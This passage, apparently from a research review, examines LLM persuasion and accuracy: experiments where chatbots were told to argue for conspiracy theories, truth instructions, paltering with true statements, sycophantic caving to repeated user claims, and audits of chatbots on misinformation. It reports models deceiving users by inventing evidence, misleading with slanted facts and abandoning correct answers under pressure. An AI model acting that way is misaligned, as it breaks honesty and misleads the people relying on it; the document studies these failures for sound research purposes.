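Persuasion and inaccuracy could rise together for two reasons. False claims might be especially persuasive, since a writer who ignores the evidence can invent whatever fact would best support an argument. Or they might be a by-product of making many claims, which persuades people but also leads an LLM to get more of them wrong. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España pointed out that neither of the big 2025 studies reports that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

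Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether inaccuracy makes a chatbot more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. Its effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test was weak, because the new instruction only lowered the model's share of accurate claims from about 75% to 73%, which could hardly affect persuasion much either way.

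Their second test compared all the versions of the chatbot in each experiment, using this equation:

```
change in attitude = constant + a × (number of claims)
                              + b × (number of inaccurate claims)
```

In the third experiment, *a* was 0.31 and *b* was −0.30, whereas *b* would have been positive if false claims were especially persuasive. Each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points. An extra inaccurate claim counts in both terms, so it was associated with a gain of only about 0.01 points (0.31 − 0.30). If two chatbots each made 20 claims, one that got six wrong would be about 1.2 points less persuasive than one that got two wrong.

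The researchers ran the same analysis on four sets of conversations. The estimate of *b* was negative in all four, and clearly negative in two. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned false claims, so *b* also reflects other differences between the chatbots. For example, the first set included some very small models that made many mistakes and probably also argued badly. Its estimate of −3.45 is too large to be the effect of a single false claim.

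One difference in the 2026 results is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked with persuasion, whereas in the third 2025 experiment the inaccurate ones seemed to add nothing. Neither result suggests that a false claim persuades better than a true one. This also fits the voter experiments, in which LLMs made more errors when they argued for candidates on the right but were not consistently more persuasive for those candidates.

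The by-product explanation is therefore the better supported of the two, at least for political arguments by these models. A particular falsehood, such as a frightening myth about a vaccine, could still be more persuasive than anything true.

### What this means for a designer

A designer who optimises for persuasion can end up with a less accurate chatbot under either explanation. Suppose a reward model scores two replies about university fees. One makes three accurate claims, and the other makes eight, of which two are false. If the reward model was trained on conversations in which more claims changed more minds, it will probably score the second reply higher. The designer sees the chatbot become more persuasive and has no reason to suspect a problem, especially if users can't spot the false claims.

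The evidence suggests that removing false claims would make a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, so operators would have less reason to resist doing it than if those claims did most of the persuading. The most persuasive conversations in 2025 contained nearly seven inaccurate claims each. If each added 0.3 points, the average for claims of any kind, removing them all would reduce the 15.9-point persuasive effect by about 2 points. If inaccurate claims add almost nothing, as the third experiment suggests, the effect would barely change. These are rough estimates from comparisons between chatbots, and no one in these experiments removed the false claims and measured the effect again. But an operator who could identify and remove them would probably keep at least seven-eighths of the persuasive effect, and could recover some of the rest by using accurate claims instead.

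## Experiments on persuading people of false claims, and on telling the chatbot to be truthful

Political questions usually have true facts on both sides, which may be why false claims added so little to persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments. A chatbot defending a false conclusion has fewer true facts to choose from, so it might be less persuasive. Researchers have tested this mainly with conspiracy theories, starting with chatbots that argued against them.

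### Arguing against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence and tried to change their minds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. More than 2,000 believers used the chatbot, known as DebunkBot, for an average of 8.4 minutes, according to American University's *Insights and Impact*. Their belief fell by 20%, and one in four became actively sceptical of the theory. The effect persisted two months later.

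*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), summarises follow-up studies which suggest that the effect came mainly from the factual content of the LLM's replies. The effect also held when people thought they were talking to an expert. The ADL found that fact-based conversations lastingly reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which people often hold for reasons of identity or prejudice.

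Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an LLM lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory about the event by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the LLM relied less on evidence than it did with older theories and more often pointed out how much was still unknown. So a chatbot can change people's minds without making confident claims it can't support.

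The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, people who had talked to the LLM about it were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no clear effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later.

In these studies, the LLM argued against theories that were mostly false. MIT Sloan reported that the 2024 team warned the same technology could also convince people to believe conspiracy theories.

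### Arguing for them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. It is a July revision of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which came out in January with slightly different figures and only the first three experiments.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An LLM then argued either for or against the theory, at random, and the participant rated their belief again. Choosing unsure people let the researchers test persuasion in both directions on the same kind of person. If they had tried to persuade sceptics and dissuade believers, any difference in the results might have come from the people rather than the arguments. The study had no control group,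 because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief after an unrelated conversation. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

In the first experiment, the LLM was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief started at an average of 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the LLM argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily, in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it.

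Large changes in belief were more common when the LLM argued for the truth, an advantage the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the LLM argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory tended to make people think there might be some truth in it, while arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

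Participants rated the misleading conversations more favourably. They gave the LLM 6.2 out of 10 for telling them something new when it argued for the theory, and 5.1 when it argued against it. They also rated its arguments for the theory as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after those conversations. One reason may be that people had picked theories they found half credible, so an LLM arguing against the theory was contradicting them. An invented fact is also almost certain to be new to the listener. The findings about ratings are less certain than those about changes in belief, though. When Costello and colleagues pooled data from all four experiments, using only the conversations in which the LLM had followed its instructions, they reported slightly better ratings for arguing against the theory.

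### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of false claim because people can rarely prove or disprove them for themselves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. University students answered 30 of these questions and then discussed five with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM which answer to defend and allowed it to give false information.

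When the students were unsure of their original answer, whether the LLM was right made no clear difference to how often it persuaded them. In the first experiment, it persuaded them in 82% of cases when it was wrong and 76% when it was right.

A later experiment was harder for the LLM. On the fifth question, it had to talk students out of a correct answer in which their average confidence was 95%. For the first four questions, some students had an LLM that always defended the right answer and others had one that always defended the wrong one. Half of the students also learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question:

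| | LLM right four times | LLM wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much more wary of an LLM that had been wrong. Among students who didn't learn them, the LLM's past accuracy made no clear difference to how wary they were. Most people who argue with a chatbot about vaccines or tuition fees are also not told afterwards which of its claims were false.

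The arguments also mattered, as a message that only stated the wrong answer changed 17% of students' minds, compared with 42% for a conversation. Students were also bad at working out why an LLM was wrong. In the first experiment, students whose LLM had been wrong four times thought it about equally likely that the LLM had made mistakes and that someone had told it to mislead them.

The students sometimes resisted false claims. On the first question in the first two experiments, which they had usually answered with great confidence, the LLM changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right but 57% of the time when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that knowing something about a subject helps people spot falsehoods. Such knowledge would be little help against a popular myth, because many users will already believe the myth or know too little to object.

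### The truth instruction

A *truth instruction* tells a chatbot to use only accurate arguments. In the third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it argued. They checked its claims much as Hackenburg's team had, but counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40 out of 100.

| | Standard GPT-4o | With truth instruction |
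|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |
| Average accuracy when arguing for | 67.5 | 85.6 |
| Average accuracy when arguing against | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| False claims when arguing for | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against | 4.5% | 4.0% |

One extra instruction cut the rise in belief by about three-fifths, from 11.9 to 4.6. The LLM also became slightly less able to argue against a theory, but that small drop could be chance. The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, so this is weaker evidence than a single randomised comparison, but the fall in the rise in belief is too large to attribute to chance.

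The instruction worked in two ways. In 14.8% of conversations, the LLM did not argue for the theory as instructed, and belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the LLM often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other 85.2%, the LLM did argue for the theory, but its arguments had only 64% of the effect of those in the second experiment.

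Together, these figures roughly reproduce the result:

```
85.2% × (64% of 11.9)  +  14.8% × (−14.4)  =  6.5 − 2.1  =  4.4 points
```

Weaker arguments alone would have cut the rise from 11.9 points to about 7.6, and non-compliance alone would have cut it to about 8.0. The two therefore seem to matter about equally, although Costello and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to non-compliance. The split is approximate, because the theories that the LLM wouldn't defend may also have been the hardest to defend.

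Other models may not follow such an instruction as well. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for LLMs, notes that models' truthfulness varies even when prompts explicitly ask for it. An operator would need to test the instruction with the chatbot's own model, subject and side of the argument.

### Misleading people with true statements

Some of the remaining 4.6-point rise may have come from false claims. The LLM made about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation, so with 5.9% of them false, most conversations would still have included at least one false claim. But false claims can't easily explain the whole rise, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate. Costello and colleagues think the LLM was paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

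Suppose a country vaccinates ten million people over 65 in one winter, and a chatbot writes:

> Ten million older people had the new vaccine this winter. About 33,000 of them died within a month of having it. The manufacturer has legal protection against lawsuits. The government has not published an investigation into each death.

All four sentences could be true and pass a claim-by-claim fact-check, but together they suggest that the vaccine killed thousands of people and that the government is hiding it. The paragraph omits that about 4% of people in this age group die in a normal year. In a group of ten million, that is about 33,000 a month (10,000,000 × 0.04 ÷ 12), so roughly this many deaths would be expected if the vaccine killed nobody. The other two sentences add suspicion but no evidence. To find out whether the vaccine killed anyone, researchers would have to compare vaccinated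 people with similar unvaccinated people.

The wording of the truth instruction may have encouraged this. It banned lies and invented evidence but still required the chatbot to persuade people of the theory, even if the events in it had never happened. If the theory is false, the chatbot can obey both parts only by misleading people with true statements. A better instruction might also ban leaving out facts that would change a reasonable person's conclusion, but Costello and colleagues did not test one.

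LLMs can slant the facts even when nobody asks them to defend a falsehood. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 LLMs or versions of them on 160 invented scenarios. In each scenario, they asked the LLM to summarise three facts in favour of something and three against it for a person making a decision. The instructions were either neutral or gave the LLM an ordinary business or institutional aim, such as increasing enrolment.

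The LLMs given an aim still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% with neutral instructions. The main changes were in order and wording. Nearly all the models moved favourable facts nearer the start, and all of them described the facts more favourably. In one scenario, a family was comparing health insurance plans. The neutral summary said they might have to pay up to $8,900 a year and warned that costs could be unpredictable. The summary meant to increase enrolment said "just $8,900" and called the very limited cover outside the plan's network an "emergency safety net". It also said this limit kept premiums low, which was not one of the facts provided, so a fact-check could have caught that part.

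To see whether readers would find such changes misleading, Giannouris and colleagues had two people compare 50 pairs of summaries, half with the highest distortion scores and half with the lowest. The readers didn't know which summary in each pair was written with an aim. In 56% of judgements on the high-scoring pairs, they picked that summary as giving a better impression than the facts justified, compared with 14% on the low-scoring pairs. A check for missing facts would have found little wrong with most of these summaries.

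*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method that trains LLMs on people's ratings of their replies, may make the problem worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that models trained this way paltered more often and more harmfully. This training resembles choosing arguments for their appeal, because a reply can earn a good rating for sounding helpful and confident even if it leaves out something important.

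### Models that refuse

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer LLMs with their normal safeguards. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each one to argue for the conspiracy theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 41% |
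| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 4% |

When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Costello and colleagues say it "almost entirely" refused, but it still argued for the theory about one time in five. The result shows that a capable model can resist this kind of misuse, but safeguards in the other three models did little to prevent it.

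Among the other three models, those that made a higher share of false claims did not have larger effects. Claude made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest average effect. Three models are too few to show a pattern, but this result fits the earlier evidence from political conversations that false claims aren't especially persuasive.

Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the models argued against it, but rose by only about 9 points when Claude or Grok argued for it, an increase that could be due to chance. So a chatbot can make someone more inclined to believe a theory without making them much more likely to spread it, at least according to what people say they would do.

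Refusal is a limited safeguard because an operator who wants to spread a conspiracy theory can switch to a model that complies. A model that refuses too readily might also reject a true but unpopular claim, though the study included too few true theories to show much about this risk. DebunkBot is supposed to make an exception for provably true claims, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*.

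Popular false arguments often support reasonable conclusions, and this is the bigger problem for argument-based chatbots. For example, a model that refuses to defend false conclusions could still argue for eating less meat by repeating the myth that meat sits in the gut for years.

### Correcting people afterwards

After the main conversation, the researchers told people in the misleading condition that the LLM had deceived them. An LLM with the full transcript then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the main conversation. In the second experiment, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues describe one participant who was initially 49% confident that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour.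 The participant's confidence rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

These results are encouraging, because people sometimes keep a false belief after learning that it's wrong. But people who heard the false case and then the correction ended up less sceptical than those who heard only the case against their theory. In the first experiment, those who heard only the case against ended 12.1 points below where they started, and about six points below the corrected group. In the second experiment, the gap between the groups was nearly ten points.

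The corrections also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce outside a study. They came within minutes, everyone was still there to read them, and the LLM had a record of what each person had been told. Admitting the deception may also have helped by giving people a reason to distrust the earlier conversation. The researchers measured belief straight after the corrections, so the results don't show how long the drop in belief lasted.

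To correct a false claim, a chatbot operator would first have to find out that it was false, then work out who had seen it. Finding those users is fairly easy with a retrieval chatbot, which can record which stored arguments it gave to each user. An LLM may have worded the same claim in many ways, so the operator would have to search the transcripts. In either case, the operator can't send a correction to an anonymous user who never returns.

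### When the chatbot is simply wrong

In all the conspiracy experiments that tested safeguards, the researchers asked the LLM to argue for something that was usually false. GPT-4o's training had given it enough information to argue more accurately, which is why one instruction could raise its average accuracy from 67.5 to 85.6. But a chatbot may repeat a popular myth because its training text mostly treats the myth as true, and an instruction to be truthful will not correct that error.

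The results for arguing against conspiracy theories give a better idea of what an honest operator could expect. GPT-4o could argue this side without inventing much, and only 4.5% of its claims were false without the truth instruction, compared with 4.0% with it. Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes by the automated checker, but others were probably things GPT-4o had wrong, and the instruction did little to reduce either kind.

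A truth instruction might help more with chatbots under pressure to produce lots of facts, like the chatbots in Hackenburg's study. It could lead them to drop the claims they were least likely to get right. It would still not fix an outdated figure, such as last year's maximum tuition fee, unless the chatbot could look up the new one. It would have no effect on a retrieval chatbot, whose replies are already written.

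Refusals and corrections by an LLM both depend on the model having the right information. LLMs can argue well against old conspiracy theories partly because people have already investigated them and published evidence that became part of the training text. The training text may contain no such evidence about a new or obscure false claim about diet or student loans. An LLM could still respond that it lacks the information, as often happened after the attempt on Trump's life, but it would first have to detect that the evidence was missing.

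## Tests and audits of chatbots in public use

In the conspiracy experiments, researchers told the LLMs which side to argue and sometimes let them invent evidence. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have no such instructions, but they can still repeat popular falsehoods. A false claim may be common in the text they learned from, or their training may have rewarded answers that people liked. They may also agree with a user who insists, or search the web and find pages that repeat the claim. An argument-based chatbot that uses the same model can repeat falsehoods for the same reasons.

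### Errors learned from people

If many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, an LLM trained on their text is more likely to repeat the myth. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, probably because they were better at imitating their training text, including its common errors.

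TruthfulQA is a poor guide to current models because its questions and answers have been online for five years, and a model may have learned them in training. Newer tests suggest that LLMs now handle the best-known myths well. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all eleven myths, even when the user claimed to be a convinced believer. Medical experts rated the replies as accurate. But the replies to convinced believers were the hardest to read, and by a standard readability formula, Claude's suited only an academic audience.

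Fact-checkers and health agencies have written a great deal about those eleven myths. For less famous errors, it isn't clear how much a few corrections in the training text help. Ars Technica's *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLMs absorbed false statements from training text that repeatedly labelled them as false. If ordinary web pages have the same effect, a model could learn an obscure myth from an article debunking it. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in the training text may greatly improve a model's answers. The results may differ because a good fact-check supplies the right answer as well as a warning.

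### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of an LLM to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Training on people's ratings probably contributes to it, since people often like answers that agree with them. Aisha Khatun told AIhub that GPT-3, an older model, agreed with between 4.8% and 26% of false statements, depending on the type, and was more likely to agree if the user put "I think" in front.

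Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether LLMs affirm false claims when a user keeps repeating them. They wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to common myths such as "Coffee stunts your growth", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven LLMs. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed the false statement in 12.3% of its 5,000 responses, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% (four responses). The other four models' rates were below 1.5%.

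These averages don't show how answers changed over the course of a conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements at first but 18 by the fiftieth repetition, and it sometimes switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Statements about obscure subjects made up 18% of the prompts but 23.4% of the affirmations.

In a second experiment, the researchers argued increasingly forcefully over 33 prompts, ending with insults. DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its responses, according to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026). That figure is doubtful because DeepSeek often answered sarcastically, and the people classifying its responses couldn't reliably interpret them (University of Arizona News, 2026).

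The researchers also showed each model its own false answers in a new conversation. Four of the seven models corrected all of their false answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four, but four is too few to conclude much about Claude. All seven models are also old by now, and few real users would repeat a sentence 50 times.

Researchers applied more realistic pressure in a climate report that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026. They challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user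 push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

Most answers never changed. Of those that did, about eight in ten changed at the first objection, which contained no evidence. If accuracy fell by 33 points in all, the first objection would account for about 26 of those points.

The two studies seem to disagree about the size of the problem because they measured different things. Rodriguez and colleagues counted the share of all responses that affirmed a falsehood. By that measure, a model that rejected each of 100 false statements 49 times and accepted it once would have a rate of only 2%, even though every conversation contained a false answer. The climate researchers measured how much accuracy the models lost under pressure, which is closer to the experience of a user who stops arguing once the model accepts the claim. They also gave the models reasons to change their answers,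 whereas the first Arizona experiment only repeated a claim.

How well a chatbot resists falsehoods also depends on the subject. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology asked LLMs more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels, including follow-ups that nudged them towards a falsehood. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time, according to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, while Claude was the most resistant. A model's training data probably contains far less about the plot of one novel than about everyday facts, such as whether cheese is green.

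None of these tests gave the chatbot a conclusion to defend. An argument-based chatbot is instructed to disagree with the user, so it may be less likely to give up its main position, but it could still concede a false point along the way. If a user tells a vaccine chatbot that the COVID-19 vaccine works by giving people a mild case of COVID, the chatbot might reply that this is true, but that a mild case is much better than a serious one. The reply supports vaccination and may well persuade the user, but it confirms a myth, since the vaccines can't give anyone COVID.

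### False pages in search results

Web search gives chatbots current information, but it also exposes them to pages that repeat false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots every month on false claims in the news. According to The Decoder, ten leading chatbots gave false information in 18% of their replies in these tests in August 2024 and in 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

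Part of the increase in false answers came from the chatbots answering more questions. In 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts, and about 26% of those answers were false (18 ÷ 69). If they had answered the rest equally well, the overall rate of false answers would have risen from 18% to 26%, about half of the actual increase. The remainder could come from unreliable web pages, or the questions they had previously declined may have been harder. The share of replies that correctly refuted the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both increases to web access and the drop in refusals.

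### Two audits with different verdicts

Two chatbot audits published in the summer of 2026 seem to contradict each other. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard and concluded that chatbots did "surprisingly well" against foreign propaganda. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, concluded that people can't rely on chatbots to check facts.

NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other assumed the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" (Russia had shelled it.) In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with access to the web. NPR also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of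 them show above their links.

NPR then checked whether each reply began with a direct and accurate answer or challenged the false assumption, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed a reply that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

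Full Fact's reporters tested chatbots as part of their daily work, starting in February. Just before publishing a fact-check, they wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. For example, three models described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and ChatGPT misidentified a video game clip as footage of Israel's missile defences.

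Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so its error rate is unknown and can be compared only roughly with NPR's. Its list of mistakes covers 33 questions that at least one model got wrong before the fact-check came out, with about 60 wrong answers in total. If all five models answered every question, about 105 of the 165 answers, or nearly two-thirds, contained no major error that Full Fact listed. The list leaves out questions that every model got right, and including them would raise the share of acceptable answers, possibly to the three-quarters that NPR found or higher.

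### Why the results differ

The timing probably explains some of the difference. Full Fact asked its questions before its own article existed, when there may have been little reliable coverage for a chatbot to find. By mid-July, some of the stories in NPR's test were months old. Wack found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when reliable sources are scarce and doubtful ones are common. Full Fact's retests fit this finding, because every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected its answer after the article appeared. But a published correction didn't always help. Two Gemini models still treated a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok corrected one mistake about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

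The claims also differed, as 27 of the 33 questions on Full Fact's list concerned a picture or video. The reporters gave the models links to social media posts instead of the files, and OpenAI objected that this affected the results. Identifying a video from a link is hard and has little to do with arguing about diet or student loans. The six errors that didn't involve a picture or video are more relevant here. In one, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but then made up a similar habit for King Charles and cited fake news articles as evidence.

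In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026), Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam studied Google's AI summaries using two false conspiracy theories, one older and one newer. The older theory, "chemtrails", holds that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The newer one holds that *15-minute cities*, a plan to put shops and services within a short walk of people's homes, are a plot to control residents. For a week in January 2026, the researchers ran neutral searches and searches that reflected conspiratorial beliefs, and compared the first page of results.

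The summaries generally rejected both conspiracy theories, although often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5% of the summaries about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Counting these summaries as failures makes the test stricter than NPR's, because such a summary might contain no false statement. In the researchers' example, Google's summary said that critics focus on "control", which "blurs the lines between convenience and surveillance", without saying whether they were right.

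The wording of questions and searches also affected these results. Searches that suggested the user believed the theory, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced noticeably different summaries from searches for "15-minute cities". Half of NPR's questions assumed that a false story was true, whereas Full Fact kept its questions neutral. NPR's test was therefore harder in this respect, which makes the chatbots' results on it more impressive.

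The most important difference for someone building a chatbot may be the one between chatbots and AI search summaries. NPR found that the summaries debunked most of the false stories but did worse than chatbots. Google's summaries were right most of the time, while Bing's usually failed. Google told The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics, that its summaries "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". If the query contains a false assumption, the closest matches may be pages that share it. A chatbot can also start from a search, but in some of NPR's examples its answer addressed where the claim had come from. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

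Full Fact tested the models through an *API*, a connection that lets other software send them questions, rather than through the chatbots that most people use. Google complained that the audit used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI raised a similar objection to Full Fact's test, and to another audit that Euronews (2026) covered in July. These objections are reasonable for judging what ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini see. But the operator of an argument-based chatbot would normally use an API, often with an older or cheaper model, so Full Fact's results may be closer to what that operator should expect.

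A chatbot's rate of failure in an audit can depend on how the audit scores non-answers. In NewsGuard's audit of June 2025, 11 chatbots gave 330 replies, of which 94 contained false information, 38 did not answer the question and 198 debunked the claim. NewsGuard (2025) counted the non-answers as failures, which gave a failure rate of 40%. Counting only false replies would have given 28%. A non-answer is a failure for a chatbot that is supposed to inform people about the news, but a persuasive chatbot that says it doesn't know has at least avoided spreading a false argument.

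NPR's comparison with ordinary web searches used a looser standard. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically, and an AI reply failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. But a muddled reply could pass. Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

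| Audit | Questions | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | 30 about foreign propaganda, half with a false assumption | Six chatbots, three kinds of search summary | Chatbots debunked about three-quarters, summaries fewer |
| Full Fact | Neutral, about claims it was about to debunk | Five models through APIs | 39 major errors, no error rate |
| Kasianenko and colleagues | Neutral and conspiratorial searches on two topics | Google's AI summaries | 12.5% of summaries on 15-minute cities treated false claims as a legitimate side |
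| NewsGuard, June 2025 | Questions about the month's false claims | 11 chatbots | 28% false, 12% non-answers |

All four audits began with claims already identified as false or suspicious, but chatbots also often make errors when answering ordinary questions. Journalists from public broadcasters, including the BBC and NPR, rated answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major factual errors in 20% of the answers and serious problems with sources in 31%, according to DW. A chatbot that does well in an audit of famous falsehoods could therefore still get a lot wrong when nothing in the question suggests that a claim may be false.

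### A chatbot marketed as uncensored

Mainstream companies at least say they want their chatbots to be accurate. Thomas and Schumann's Euronews article *Uncensored AI* (June 2026) reported that conservative influencers were using a chatbot of the same name to spread disinformation about Europe. The chatbot's site advertises it as an alternative to popular chatbots. According to the Polish broadcaster TVP Info, NewsGuard found that some social media users were using it to promote false political claims and conspiracy theories.

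These findings are about how people use the chatbot's answers, so they can't be ranked alongside NPR's or Full Fact's. They show how one bad answer can reach far more people than the person who asked. An influencer can ask several chatbots the same question and share whichever reply supports their view, and that reply is more appealing because it seems to come from a neutral machine. Improving the mainstream chatbots won't prevent this as long as one popular chatbot gives the answer an influencer wants.

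### Persuasion that nobody asked for

The audits above test chatbots as sources of information, but general chatbots also argue. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) measured how often LLMs use persuasive techniques without being asked to. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge. Using an LLM to play 15 kinds of user, they simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed the models to be persuasive in half the conversations and gave them only minimal instructions in the rest.

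Another LLM checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. In the conversations without an instruction to persuade, it found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common were appeals to logic (69% of replies) and framing, which means presenting something in a particular light (34%). Of 372 popular replies that people had written to the same Reddit posts, 63% contained at least one technique and 23% appealed to logic.

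The figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any useful explanation gives reasons, which the list of techniques counts as an appeal to logic. LLMs also tend to write long replies, which makes at least one of the 40 techniques more likely to appear. The LLM that classified the replies will have made some mistakes too, since even the two experts whose judgements it had to match agreed only moderately on the rarer techniques. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show whether anyone would have changed their mind.

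The share of replies that used evidence such as statistics was about 11 percentage points higher for LLMs than for people, who relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. The paper opens with the example of a student with depression who asks for advice and receives sympathy, along with figures for the number of depressed Americans and the rise in demand for counselling. The student didn't ask for either figure and has little reason to check them. Hackenburg's experiments suggest that replies full of facts change minds most. A general chatbot can therefore spread a false argument in much the same way as a chatbot designed to persuade, although the study comparing LLMs with people didn't measure how accurate the LLMs' claims were.

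### What audits cannot show

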